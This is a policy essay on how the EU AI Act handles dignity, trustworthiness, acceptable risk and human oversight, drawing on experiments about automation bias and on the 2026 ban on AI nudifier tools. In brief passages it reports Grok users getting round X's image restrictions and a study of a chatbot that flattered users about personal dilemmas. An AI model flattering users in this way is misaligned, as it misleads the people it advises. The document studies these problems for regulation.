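Teo (2025), in *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, finds the role of dignity in the Act "unclear and inconsistent". The recitals support this finding, since dignity is a value in Recital 28 and a right in Recital 31. Teo doubts that the Act can deal with new threats from AI, but she does not want to abandon the concept of dignity and calls for more research on it, including studies in which the people affected take part. In *Human dignity and AI*, Teo (2023) had already asked what dignity could contribute where separate rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, do not cover a problem.

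Orwat and colleagues explain that the gap is hard to close because of "normative ambiguity", meaning that the people who regulate a risk disagree about which values and concepts should count. Clear criteria can't exist while they disagree, and nobody has yet developed criteria for dignity that are good enough for a risk assessment or a design specification. Someone would first have to settle what counts as reducing a person to an object, or when a person has really consented to a decision whose criteria she does not know.

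Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation was meant to protect dignity by stopping organisations from treating people as mere objects of an automated assessment. But it has so many exceptions that, according to Orwat and colleagues, it now mainly regulates the conditions under which full automation is allowed.

Orwat and colleagues would therefore have lawmakers define in advance when automated decisions are forbidden. Two candidates are decisions whose criteria and weights the deployer cannot explain to the person affected, and decisions about goods essential to a decent life. The second ban would probably prevent the city from letting software alone decide on the housing allowance. Orwat and colleagues also want dignity to shape the job of the person who oversees a high-risk system. That person should check that the software is working, but also look at the claimant's actual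 situation and give her reasons. Unlike Rueda and colleagues, they think somebody still has to work out what dignity requires.

The best argument for keeping the word "dignity" is that it can rule out some options. Most rights are open to compromise. A state may read a suspect's letters if the crime is serious enough, and an employer may monitor a warehouse if it has a good reason. Di Carpegna Brivio argues that dignity is different because it ties all the other rights to a principle "subtracted from any balancing technique". This matters particularly for AI, because the benefits of automation are easy to express in money or minutes saved, and a long enough list of benefits can outweigh almost any ordinary interest. The expert group had the same idea in 2019, when it called some rights absolute.

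The ruling on hijacked aircraft shows that dignity can limit trade-offs. Once a court has found a violation, nothing can justify it, so the whole dispute is about what counts as a violation. The German judges had to decide that shooting down a plane would treat its passengers as objects but not its hijackers. A welfare office that wants to automate will say that its software does not treat claimants as objects, and the principle alone is not enough to refute that claim. Dignity limits trade-offs only after someone with authority has applied it to a particular practice. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley, who defend the concept, accept that it may have relatively little effect in court on digital practices. They value it more as a way of questioning those practices, and warn that European values can serve as a façade for market regulation.

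### How a scandal became a ban

The ban on sexualised deepfakes is the clearest recent case of lawmakers applying dignity to a particular practice. It grew out of a specific misuse of AI rather than a debate about principles. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had been making sexualised pictures of real people. Euronews (2026) reports that, after a backlash and a formal investigation by the Commission, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing. Some users still got around the restrictions.

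The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained no such ban, and sources differ on who deserves credit for adding it. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), credits the Council, whose March 2026 negotiating position covered "nudifier apps" and AI-generated child abuse material, and notes that Parliament put forward an equivalent ban at the same time. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* traces Parliament's version to the Green group's own initiative during negotiations in Parliament. Both accounts can be true. The Council adopted its position on 13 March, about two weeks before Parliament, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), but these dates do not show who first proposed the ban.

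There was little opposition. The European Parliament approved the final Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, although that vote was on the whole package.

The politicians had dignity in mind. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, said that the tools strip women of "their dignity". Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, did not use the word, but he described the apps' purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" women, which covers two of the four meanings of dignity. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Omnibus, mention dignity three times in the passages on the new bans. They also cite eight provisions of the Charter that the bans protect, beginning with Article 1.

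None of this language is in the articles. There, lawmakers broke the harm down into elements that an inspector can check: the material must be realistic, it must show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show that person in sexually explicit activity, and the person must not have given explicit consent to it. Tech Policy Press, in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, explains that a person can be identifiable by a name, a location or an online identifier as well as by a face.

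The obligations differ for providers, who make a system, and deployers, who use it. A provider may not sell a system intended for such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without major technical changes. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing them. If a design studio asks an image generator for a beach scene and accidentally gets an illegal picture, the studio has not violated the ban, though the provider may have.

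AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act deal mainly with how such pictures spread on platforms. The new ban adds to these rules by applying to the tool itself, before anyone has posted anything.

The ban's precise wording also excludes some humiliating images. It does not cover realistic pictures of a partly undressed person if no intimate parts are visible. A man who uses AI to put a colleague in a bikini and sends the picture round the office humiliates her without breaking this rule, even though X had blocked some pictures of that kind. The ban also does not cover brightening a leaked nude photograph, because that does not increase the exposure. Other laws may help these victims, and the lawmakers expressly left national remedies for violations of dignity intact.

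Under the 2026 law, whether an image of an adult is legal depends on consent, so the lawmakers in effect chose to interpret dignity as autonomy. The German judges in the Omega case had interpreted it differently, holding that the players' consent was irrelevant. The 2026 law also does not accept consent as an excuse for child abuse material.

The ban falls short of the absolute limit that di Carpegna Brivio has in mind. The lawmakers defended it as a proportionate restriction on free expression and the freedom to run a business, citing its narrow scope as one reason. They also require only reasonable safeguards from providers of general image generators, so some abusive pictures will get through even when the provider has complied. Within its scope, however, the ban does not allow the usual weighing of harms against benefits. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs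 without their consent cannot defend itself by showing that the app is popular, profitable or technically impressive. The first disputes over the ban will probably be about which safeguards are reasonable.

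## Trust: from a relationship between people to an acceptable level of risk

Lawmakers left the word "dignity" out of the AI Act's articles but put "trustworthy" in Article 1. Under that article, the law is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. No article defines "trustworthy". A company that wants to know how to make a system trustworthy has to look at the requirements for high-risk systems. The most general of these, Article 9, requires the remaining risks to be acceptable, which is quite different from what people usually mean by trusting someone.

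### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) defines trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party while uncertain about that party's intentions. Trustworthiness means deserving trust. Reliance only means counting on something to work.

A woman applying for a loan trusts the bank's adviser if she believes he will consider her case honestly, and he is trustworthy if he does. She merely relies on the online form to send her figures. She would feel betrayed if the adviser lied to her, but only annoyed if the form crashed.

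A bank customer can trust an adviser who does not deserve it, or have good reasons to distrust one who does, for instance if banks have long discriminated against people like her. She may also rely on scoring software without trusting it, because every bank in town uses it. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, make a similar point about hospitals. A patient may consider a hospital reliable because its procedures are complete and up to date, but still not trust it if she doubts that the staff care about her.

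In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) review 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and point out that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for a quality of the system and for people's perception of it. A survey can measure the perception, but a system that scores well may still be unreliable or unfair.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *The problem with trust* (Krüger and Wilson, 2022) quotes him arguing that only humans can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* warns that if people attribute responsibility to machines, which cannot be held responsible, they may weaken the rules on accountability and liability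 that apply to humans.

Other philosophers think the term can be rescued. Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Ferrario (2026) builds on this account in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, arguing that an AI system is worthy of trust if it keeps to a documented set of commitments about matters such as accuracy, bias and explanations. An auditor could check whether it does. But a person or a company has to write the document, and if the credit software breaks a commitment, the refused applicant will have to complain to the bank or the provider. Ferrario's account need not conflict with Metzinger's about who must answer for the software.

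In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) place trust entirely in people again. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are understood through their relationships with others, and describe trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates, including those with developers, deployers and lawmakers. They want developers to work with communities for years, which no certificate could replace. This approach suits a village clinic better than a credit bureau with millions of files, but it explains why someone might understand a system well and still reject it.

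### What the "ecosystem of trust" was for

The Commission's 2020 White Paper gave a largely economic reason for caring about trust. Laux and colleagues document that the Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and identified lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake". It proposed an "ecosystem of trust", a set of rules that would give citizens the confidence to use AI applications. It also thought it essential that public services, especially healthcare and transport, start using AI "rapidly".

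The plan was therefore that rules would make AI trustworthy, citizens would notice and trust it, and they would then use it more. The White Paper's two aims, promoting AI and dealing with its risks, can conflict at the second step. Trust increases uptake whether or not the system deserves it, but an applicant who trusts a faulty credit score is worse off than one who contests it.

Article 1 keeps both aims by promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, but it leaves out the human trust that linked them. *Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, although Ho and Caals count more than 20 uses of "trustworthy", "trust" and related words in it.

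### From risk to acceptable risk in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. This work has four main steps.

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It estimates how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse, and updates this with data collected after the sale.
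3. It removes or reduces the risks through design as far as technically feasible, controls those it cannot remove, and informs deployers.
4. It makes sure that the residual risk, meaning what remains after these measures, is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the problem is that banks should not score a certain group of people at all, the article provides no way to address it.

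The negotiators disagreed about how much risk reduction is enough. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while Parliament wanted to introduce the standard of what is "reasonably" acceptable. The summarised paper favoured Parliament's approach because it better fit the law's promise of a proportionate burden. The final text requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without "reasonably". The phrase doesn't specify who does the judging, so readers have to infer it from the rest of the law.

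Suppose a company sells banks software that scores loan applicants, one of the uses on the high-risk list. The company estimates that 9,000 out of 10,000 applicants would repay. The hazard is that the software refuses some of these 9,000, particularly people with a short credit history, many of whom are young or recent immigrants. The company reduces these refusals by adding records of rent payments to the data.

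| Applicants who would repay | Number | Wrongly refused at first | Wrongly refused after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 8,000 | 600 (7.5%) | 600 (7.5%) |
| Short credit history | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) |
| All | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 780 (8.7%) |

The residual risk is now 780 wrongful refusals. Article 9 provides neither a threshold nor a baseline to compare this with. The software is an improvement if the banks' own staff used to refuse 12% of creditworthy applicants, but it looks poor if a competitor's product refuses 6%. The article also leaves open how to weigh the total number of wrongful refusals against their distribution. Fewer people are wrongly refused than before, but applicants with a short history are still more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused.

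The company could always reduce wrongful refusals by lowering the score that an applicant needs, so the phrase "technically feasible" does not determine how many are acceptable. If the software approved everybody, it would wrongly refuse nobody, but 1,000 people would receive loans they cannot repay. Somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept to prevent one ruinous loan. Like the choice between selection rates and error rates in hiring, this is not a technical question. Even the 780 is uncertain, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

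The provider first decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it can sell the software only if it decides that it is. For credit scoring, the provider may also carry out the conformity assessment itself. The bank must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, and it can decline to buy, but it does not approve the provider's judgement. A market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation later, and it can demand changes even to a system that meets all the requirements if the system still presents a risk. Applicants have no part in the judgement, though one who is refused credit may ask the bank afterwards what role the software played in the refusal.

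### The conflation argument

Laux and colleagues argue that the law conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, where "unacceptable" risks lead to a ban, residual risks must be acceptable, and a conformity assessment is supposed to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The idea of acceptability came from the expert group and was absent from the White Paper. The group's 2019 checklist asked developers, for example, whether they could tell if a system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions".

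Their main objection is to who decides which risks are acceptable. This is a question of values, and the law leaves it mostly to experts at companies that want to sell the product. Laux and colleagues call this paternalistic, since citizens may see the same risks quite differently. More recent evidence suggests that they do. For *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 laypeople about 48 AI systems. The participants saw moderate risk in all 48 and wanted every one regulated but none banned outright, which does not match the Act's division into tiers. The study does not show that laypeople would judge the credit software's 780 refusals better than its provider would, but they might well disagree with the provider.

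Laux and colleagues also object that trustworthiness develops through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so nobody can establish it before a product goes on sale. This objection is less convincing against Article 9, which makes risk management a continuous process. The provider has to repeat its judgement as new data come in, but the judgement is still the provider's own.

Companies could also win trust without deserving it. In a Japanese experiment by the public administration scholar Naomi Aoki, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan when they read that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance may raise trust even if the human has almost no influence on the result. Independent inspectors could expose this, but under the proposal, providers can choose which inspection body, called a notified body, to hire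 and pay. These bodies therefore have a reason to be lenient.

Lawmakers have since added rights to complain and to receive an explanation, which partly meet the demand for accountability. Neither right gives the people affected a say in how much risk is acceptable.

### The reply: regulators can govern risks but not attitudes

Laux and colleagues accept that nobody can create trust on command, whereas institutions can enforce trustworthiness through contracts, audits and penalties. Defenders of the Act can build on this distinction. An inspector can check an error rate or a record of tests but cannot order a loan applicant to feel confident, and a government that tried to produce that confidence directly would have to use persuasion, such as advertising.

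Even honest attempts to earn trust can fail. The United Kingdom required detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of laboratory animals, partly to show that scientists had nothing to hide. According to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Laux and colleagues cite, the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. If lawmakers had judged the policy by its effect on trust, they would have had a reason to publish less.

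Ho and Caals defend risk rules differently. Nobody has time to investigate every system they depend on, so people need substitutes for first-hand knowledge, which Ho and Caals call proxies of trustworthiness. The Act supplies such proxies and divides the checking among providers, deployers and public authorities. A loan applicant doesn't need to understand the software if she has reason to think somebody competent has examined it.

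This is a good case for regulating risks instead of feelings. But it does not explain why the provider should decide which risks are acceptable, and the proxy is only as good as that decision. It also does not justify the word "trustworthy". "AI whose remaining risks its provider considers acceptable" would describe many high-risk systems more accurately.

### What studies of the phrase found

*How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) is a close reading of the expert group's guidelines and policy recommendations. It uses the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a term that has some meaning but is open enough for rivals to unite behind it. For example, supporters of green growth and people who want the economy to shrink can both demand "sustainability". On this reading, the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" was useful because it kept lawyers,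 ethicists and industry in one coalition.

Stamboliev and Christiaens then concluded that industry's interpretation dominated within the coalition. They found that ethics mostly appears after innovation, like a "fire extinguisher". The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles but neglect conflicts between ethics and profit, such as between fair hiring and cheap CV screening. The "you" in the checklist is someone with the power to make company policy, since an ordinary user could hardly answer a question about "your data sets".

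The last observation is correct, though a list written for AI developers has to address them. Stamboliev and Christiaens go too far when they claim that the guidelines exclude the question of whether to pursue a project at all, since the passage on unacceptable trade-offs raises it. They acknowledge that they offer a partial reading of one document, and that the line between "ethics" and "industry" is blurred in practice.

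Krüger and Wilson's review was broader but less detailed. It assessed over 100 publications on AI and society, including 65 journal articles and 29 government strategies and white papers. They found that writers increasingly treat trust as a resource to extract, because AI services need users who willingly supply data, and pay less attention to whether the systems deserve that trust. They acknowledge that their sample was selective, so it cannot establish how common this is. But the White Paper's argument about uptake fits the pattern well. Evers (2024) compared the Commission with Google and Microsoft and similarly concluded that both sides used ethics to promote growth or business.

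*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among heads of research institutes at George Washington University, argues that people with different worldviews interpret the term differently, so a better definition would not remove the disagreement. Like Stamboliev and Christiaens, it treats the phrase as open to different interpretations, but its explanation does not depend on industry having captured the phrase.

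### Do rules and labels change public trust?

The White Paper's chain depends on citizens knowing about the rules, because a law can hardly reassure people who have never heard of it, even if it makes products safer. In a survey of 1,001 Germans for the TÜV Association, an inspection and certification organisation, 72% had never heard of the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. The survey also found that 68% had little or no confidence that government policy would limit the dangers of AI.

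In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to the technology site dev.ua. Combs (2025), in *AI anxiety*, adds that people tended to trust their own country most. Because the poll measured trust in regulators, and did so before most of the Act applied, it cannot show whether the Act earned the EU that trust or whether the trust extends to any AI system.

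Governments that use AI themselves face more doubt. In a survey for the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), an average of 35% of people across member countries were not confident that government AI would meet any of six expectations. People expected better service (43%) more often than fair treatment (35%) or protection of their personal data (32%). Those who believed that their government regulates new technologies appropriately were more optimistic, which is consistent with the White Paper's argument. But this is a correlation, and people who trust their government in general may answer both questions more positively.

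When Laux and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2022, they found 541 papers on trust, AI and the public sector. Only nine were empirical studies that addressed their question about citizens' trust in institutions, and none of these had participants from the EU. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest have since tested whether a government can convince citizens that its AI project is trustworthy, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for the policy in their online experiment in Belgium, and participants' existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better.

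Certification labels have had mixed effects on trust. In three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a "Trustworthy AI" label increased both trust and the intention to use a system. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one, and seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled ones less. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes an earlier study that found no such increase, perhaps because labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser, though what people say about certificates may differ from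 how they react to them.

The AI Act requires a mark somewhat different from these labels. Providers of high-risk systems must apply the CE marking, the sign of conformity also used on toys. In the credit example, the bank would see the marking when buying the software, but the applicant would normally see only the bank's website.

A label that people do see may change their attitude but barely change their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about its flattery, with or without a description of the effects. The flattery warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect,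 and trust in its performance by 0.11. They had little effect on how far participants followed its advice. The plain AI notice, which resembles the disclosure that the Act requires for chatbots, made no detectable difference to either.

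## Human-centredness: from a slogan to a person who can intervene

Article 1 of the AI Act pairs "trustworthy" with "human-centric" and defines neither. Part of the trouble with "human-centric" is that hardly anyone would object to it. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher in the expert group, called the approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true" (reported in Krištofík, 2026, *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). But people who use the word usually make at least one of three claims: that AI should serve human welfare, that people should take part in its design, or that a person should be able to control it.

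### What the word means to designers and to lawmakers

Human-centredness is older in engineering than in AI policy. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, recounts that until the Second World War, engineers mainly trained operators to suit the machine, and afterwards began to adapt the machine to the operator. In the 1980s, non-experts began using personal computers, and human-centred design grew out of the difficulties they had. Xu applies the same approach to AI and makes all three claims: developers should build AI "for" people and "with" them, AI should strengthen people's abilities instead of replacing them, and people should keep the final authority.

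The claims do not depend on each other. A hospital could buy scheduling software that shortens waiting times without consulting any nurses. Nurses could help design a system that they then cannot overrule during a night shift. A manager can have full control over software that benefits only the hospital's accountants.

The expert group's 2019 guidelines tied human-centric AI to the common good and to "improving human welfare and freedom". Their glossary adds respect for fundamental rights and consideration for the environment and other living beings. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published alongside the guidelines, called AI "a tool that has to serve people". That phrase survived almost intact in the Act, under which AI should be "a tool for people" with the final purpose of making their lives better (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 6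 Human-centric technology*).

| Claim | In the 2019 documents | In the AI Act | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should serve human welfare | The stated purpose of human-centric AI | Recital 6 | Nobody |
| People should take part in its design | Advice to involve citizens and consult those affected | A suggested topic for voluntary codes | Nobody |
| A person should be able to control it | Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |

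### What became of welfare and participation

Parliament's 2023 amendments included a stronger recital, under which AI should not replace human autonomy and should primarily serve society and the common good. The negotiators kept the references to AI as a tool and to well-being, and dropped the rest. Neither version would have bound a company. The articles have the narrower aim of protecting people from harm to their health, safety and rights. A provider of hiring software must address the risk of discrimination, but it does not have to show that the software makes anyone better off.

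There is good reason for this, since inspectors who could ban products they considered pointless would have a great deal of power. Manufacturers of ordinary products such as toasters do not have to prove that their products make people happier.

*The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026) gives human-centredness more credit, treating Article 1 as a "normative compass" that requires every later rule to be interpreted in light of fundamental rights. A court might well agree, but that would strengthen the protection of rights, which the Act names anyway, and do little for welfare or participation. *Between Principle and Practice* (Mesarčík and Slosiarová, 2026) compares the Act with the principles of digital humanism, including technology's duty to strengthen democracy and society, and concludes that the Act fulfils them only in part.

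The proposals on participation started out more concrete, so there was more in them to cut. In 2019 the Commission recommended "mechanisms ensuring participation, in particular of citizens" in the development of AI, and advised consulting the people a system affects throughout the system's life. Parliament's 2023 text would have made employers consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system at work. The final law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, only requires employers to inform the representatives and the workers concerned. The same negotiations also reduced the duty to consult outside bodies during a fundamental rights impact assessment.

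Article 2 still lets governments keep or adopt laws that are more favourable to workers, and it allows collective agreements to go further. German works councils, for example, already have a say over software that can monitor staff. Job applicants are worse off. They bear the risk of a wrongful rejection, but they have no representatives who could be consulted, and the employer only has to tell them that it is using the system.

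### Article 14, point by point

Control fared much better. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. A provider can build a safeguard into the software, such as a screen that sends no rejection until a person confirms it, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

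The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the employer with 300 applicants asks a recruiter to oversee its hiring software.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider might supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | A manual explaining that the tests covered only office jobs | The employer uses it to hire drivers |
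| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | A warning on the screen | She reads the warning and follows the software anyway |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 70 is a rank, not a 70% chance of success | She has no time to look at the reasons behind the score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that restores a rejected applicant | Her manager asks her to justify every use of the button |
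| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button | The rejections have already gone out |

The law requires providers to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company can supply a manual or a button, but it can't guarantee that awareness. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen, but that doesn't show the warning works. The warnings about flattering chatbots changed people's opinions of the chatbot but hardly affected how far they followed its advice.

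Article 14 sets a more precise rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on CCTV against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But this check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this exception.

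Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act shows no change to Article 14 in 2026, although the Digital Omnibus postponed it along with the other high-risk requirements.

### Being present and being able to overrule

Having a human somewhere in the process is not enough to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and so seems to require a person to take part in each decision. Under Article 14, an overseer need not take part in each decision, as long as she can intervene. The paper argues that good oversight of this kind may protect people better than a clerk who approves every case, which seems right if the clerk approves cases without exception.

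The Commission has taken a similar position on exemptions from the high-risk rules. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt if they do not materially influence a decision. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, make clear that an employer cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output.

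Whether the recruiter can overturn it depends mostly on her employer. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Commission's original proposal lacked this duty, so the negotiations that weakened participation also strengthened human control. The duty is also stricter than the general one on AI literacy. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither it nor Article 14 mentions time. If the recruiter has one working day of seven and a half hours for 300 applications, she can spend 90 seconds on each. An authority could argue that "necessary support" includes a second day, but neither article says so.

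*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for those who build or use hiring systems: who is responsible for oversight, whether overseers have the training to recognise the risks, and how they find out about anomalies. The questions are sensible but have the same weakness as the expert group's checklist, because an employer could answer all three in good faith without knowing whether its recruiter has ever caught a mistake.

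### Do overseers catch the mistakes?

Researchers had doubts about human oversight well before the AI Act. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt software that is faulty or should not be used at all.

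The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, has since run a large experiment to test whether professionals would correct discriminatory software (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. The researchers used these results and the participants' personal details to train models to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

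The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking and had each choose between applicants in 12 pairs, for almost 17,000 choices in all. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some chose without software. The others saw the software's grades and an explanation of them, and those with the generic version also learned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

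| Software | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | They favoured women | They favoured Germans |
| Fair | 474 | The bias disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic | 477 | They favoured men | They favoured Germans |

The generic software favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The professionals were supposed to be the safeguard, but their decisions shifted in the same direction despite the warning. They were also no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory one.

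However, participants often overrode the software. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by following either version of the software throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, concludes that participants were averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias, and that they overrode the software partly to suit their own preferences.

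This is a problem for Article 14, which addresses the risk that overseers rely too much on a system but not the risk that they overrule it for bad reasons. A group of people can reject much of a system's advice and still end up with its bias, because small influences in the same direction add up over thousands of choices.

The experiment does not prove that oversight must fail. Participants chose between two rows of a table for a few euros, which is not much like hiring a colleague, and some doubted that the software could judge an interview. The researchers varied only the software, not the overseers' training, time or authority, which Article 26 is mainly about. Their interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that authority matters a good deal. The interviewees put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also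 complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a more recent University of Washington experiment that found much more deference. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified. With biased advice, participants chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time.

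The two results can be reconciled. When candidates are equally qualified, the AI's recommendation may be the only thing that separates them, and following it seems harmless. The professionals in the European experiment could see differences in education, income and interview scores, so they had reasons, good or bad, to disagree with the AI. Job experience doesn't solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

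### Blame without control

An overseer who cannot prevent mistakes may still have to answer for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure to protect the company and its technology. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of token oversight, cites her work. Green makes a similar charge against public bodies and their suppliers. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

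The chief had a point, since detectives should not arrest somebody on the strength of a computer match. But busy people are likely to make that mistake when a machine is usually helpful, and whoever bought the machine could have foreseen it.

The AI Act's record-keeping rules could make this worse. For remote biometric identification, the system's log must identify the people who verified each result. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could immediately find two names, but could not tell from the log whether those two people had the training to notice the error or the authority to object. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for both, so a careful investigator would look beyond the names, but disciplining an officer is easier than questioning a procurement decision.

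### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Defenders of oversight reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, which employers can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists some of what an overseer needs. She must know that she may override the system, and overriding it must not hurt her career, even if her employer measures how many cases she gets through. Her training should include cases that the system is known to get wrong. She should also see the system's confidence level, and the reasons for it, when she decides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on co-design workshops, likewise argues that researchers have concentrated on explaining the AI to the overseer and have overlooked her job itself.

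Some evidence supports this reply. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations, but most of the bias remained.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, makes a more modest claim. It treats oversight as one of several layers of safety, because no overseer can deal with every risk, and says oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention creates as well as those of the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, similarly recommends monitoring the combined results of people and software, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

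Some systems give even a well-prepared overseer little chance to intervene. The usual models of oversight are based on software that produces a result and a person who receives it. But an AI agent that finds candidates, writes to them and books interviews has acted many times before the recruiter sees a list.

Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. This would bring back some of the participation that the AI Act left to voluntary codes. It would also be slow, and an agency with a long backlog of claims could fairly object that waiting harms people too.

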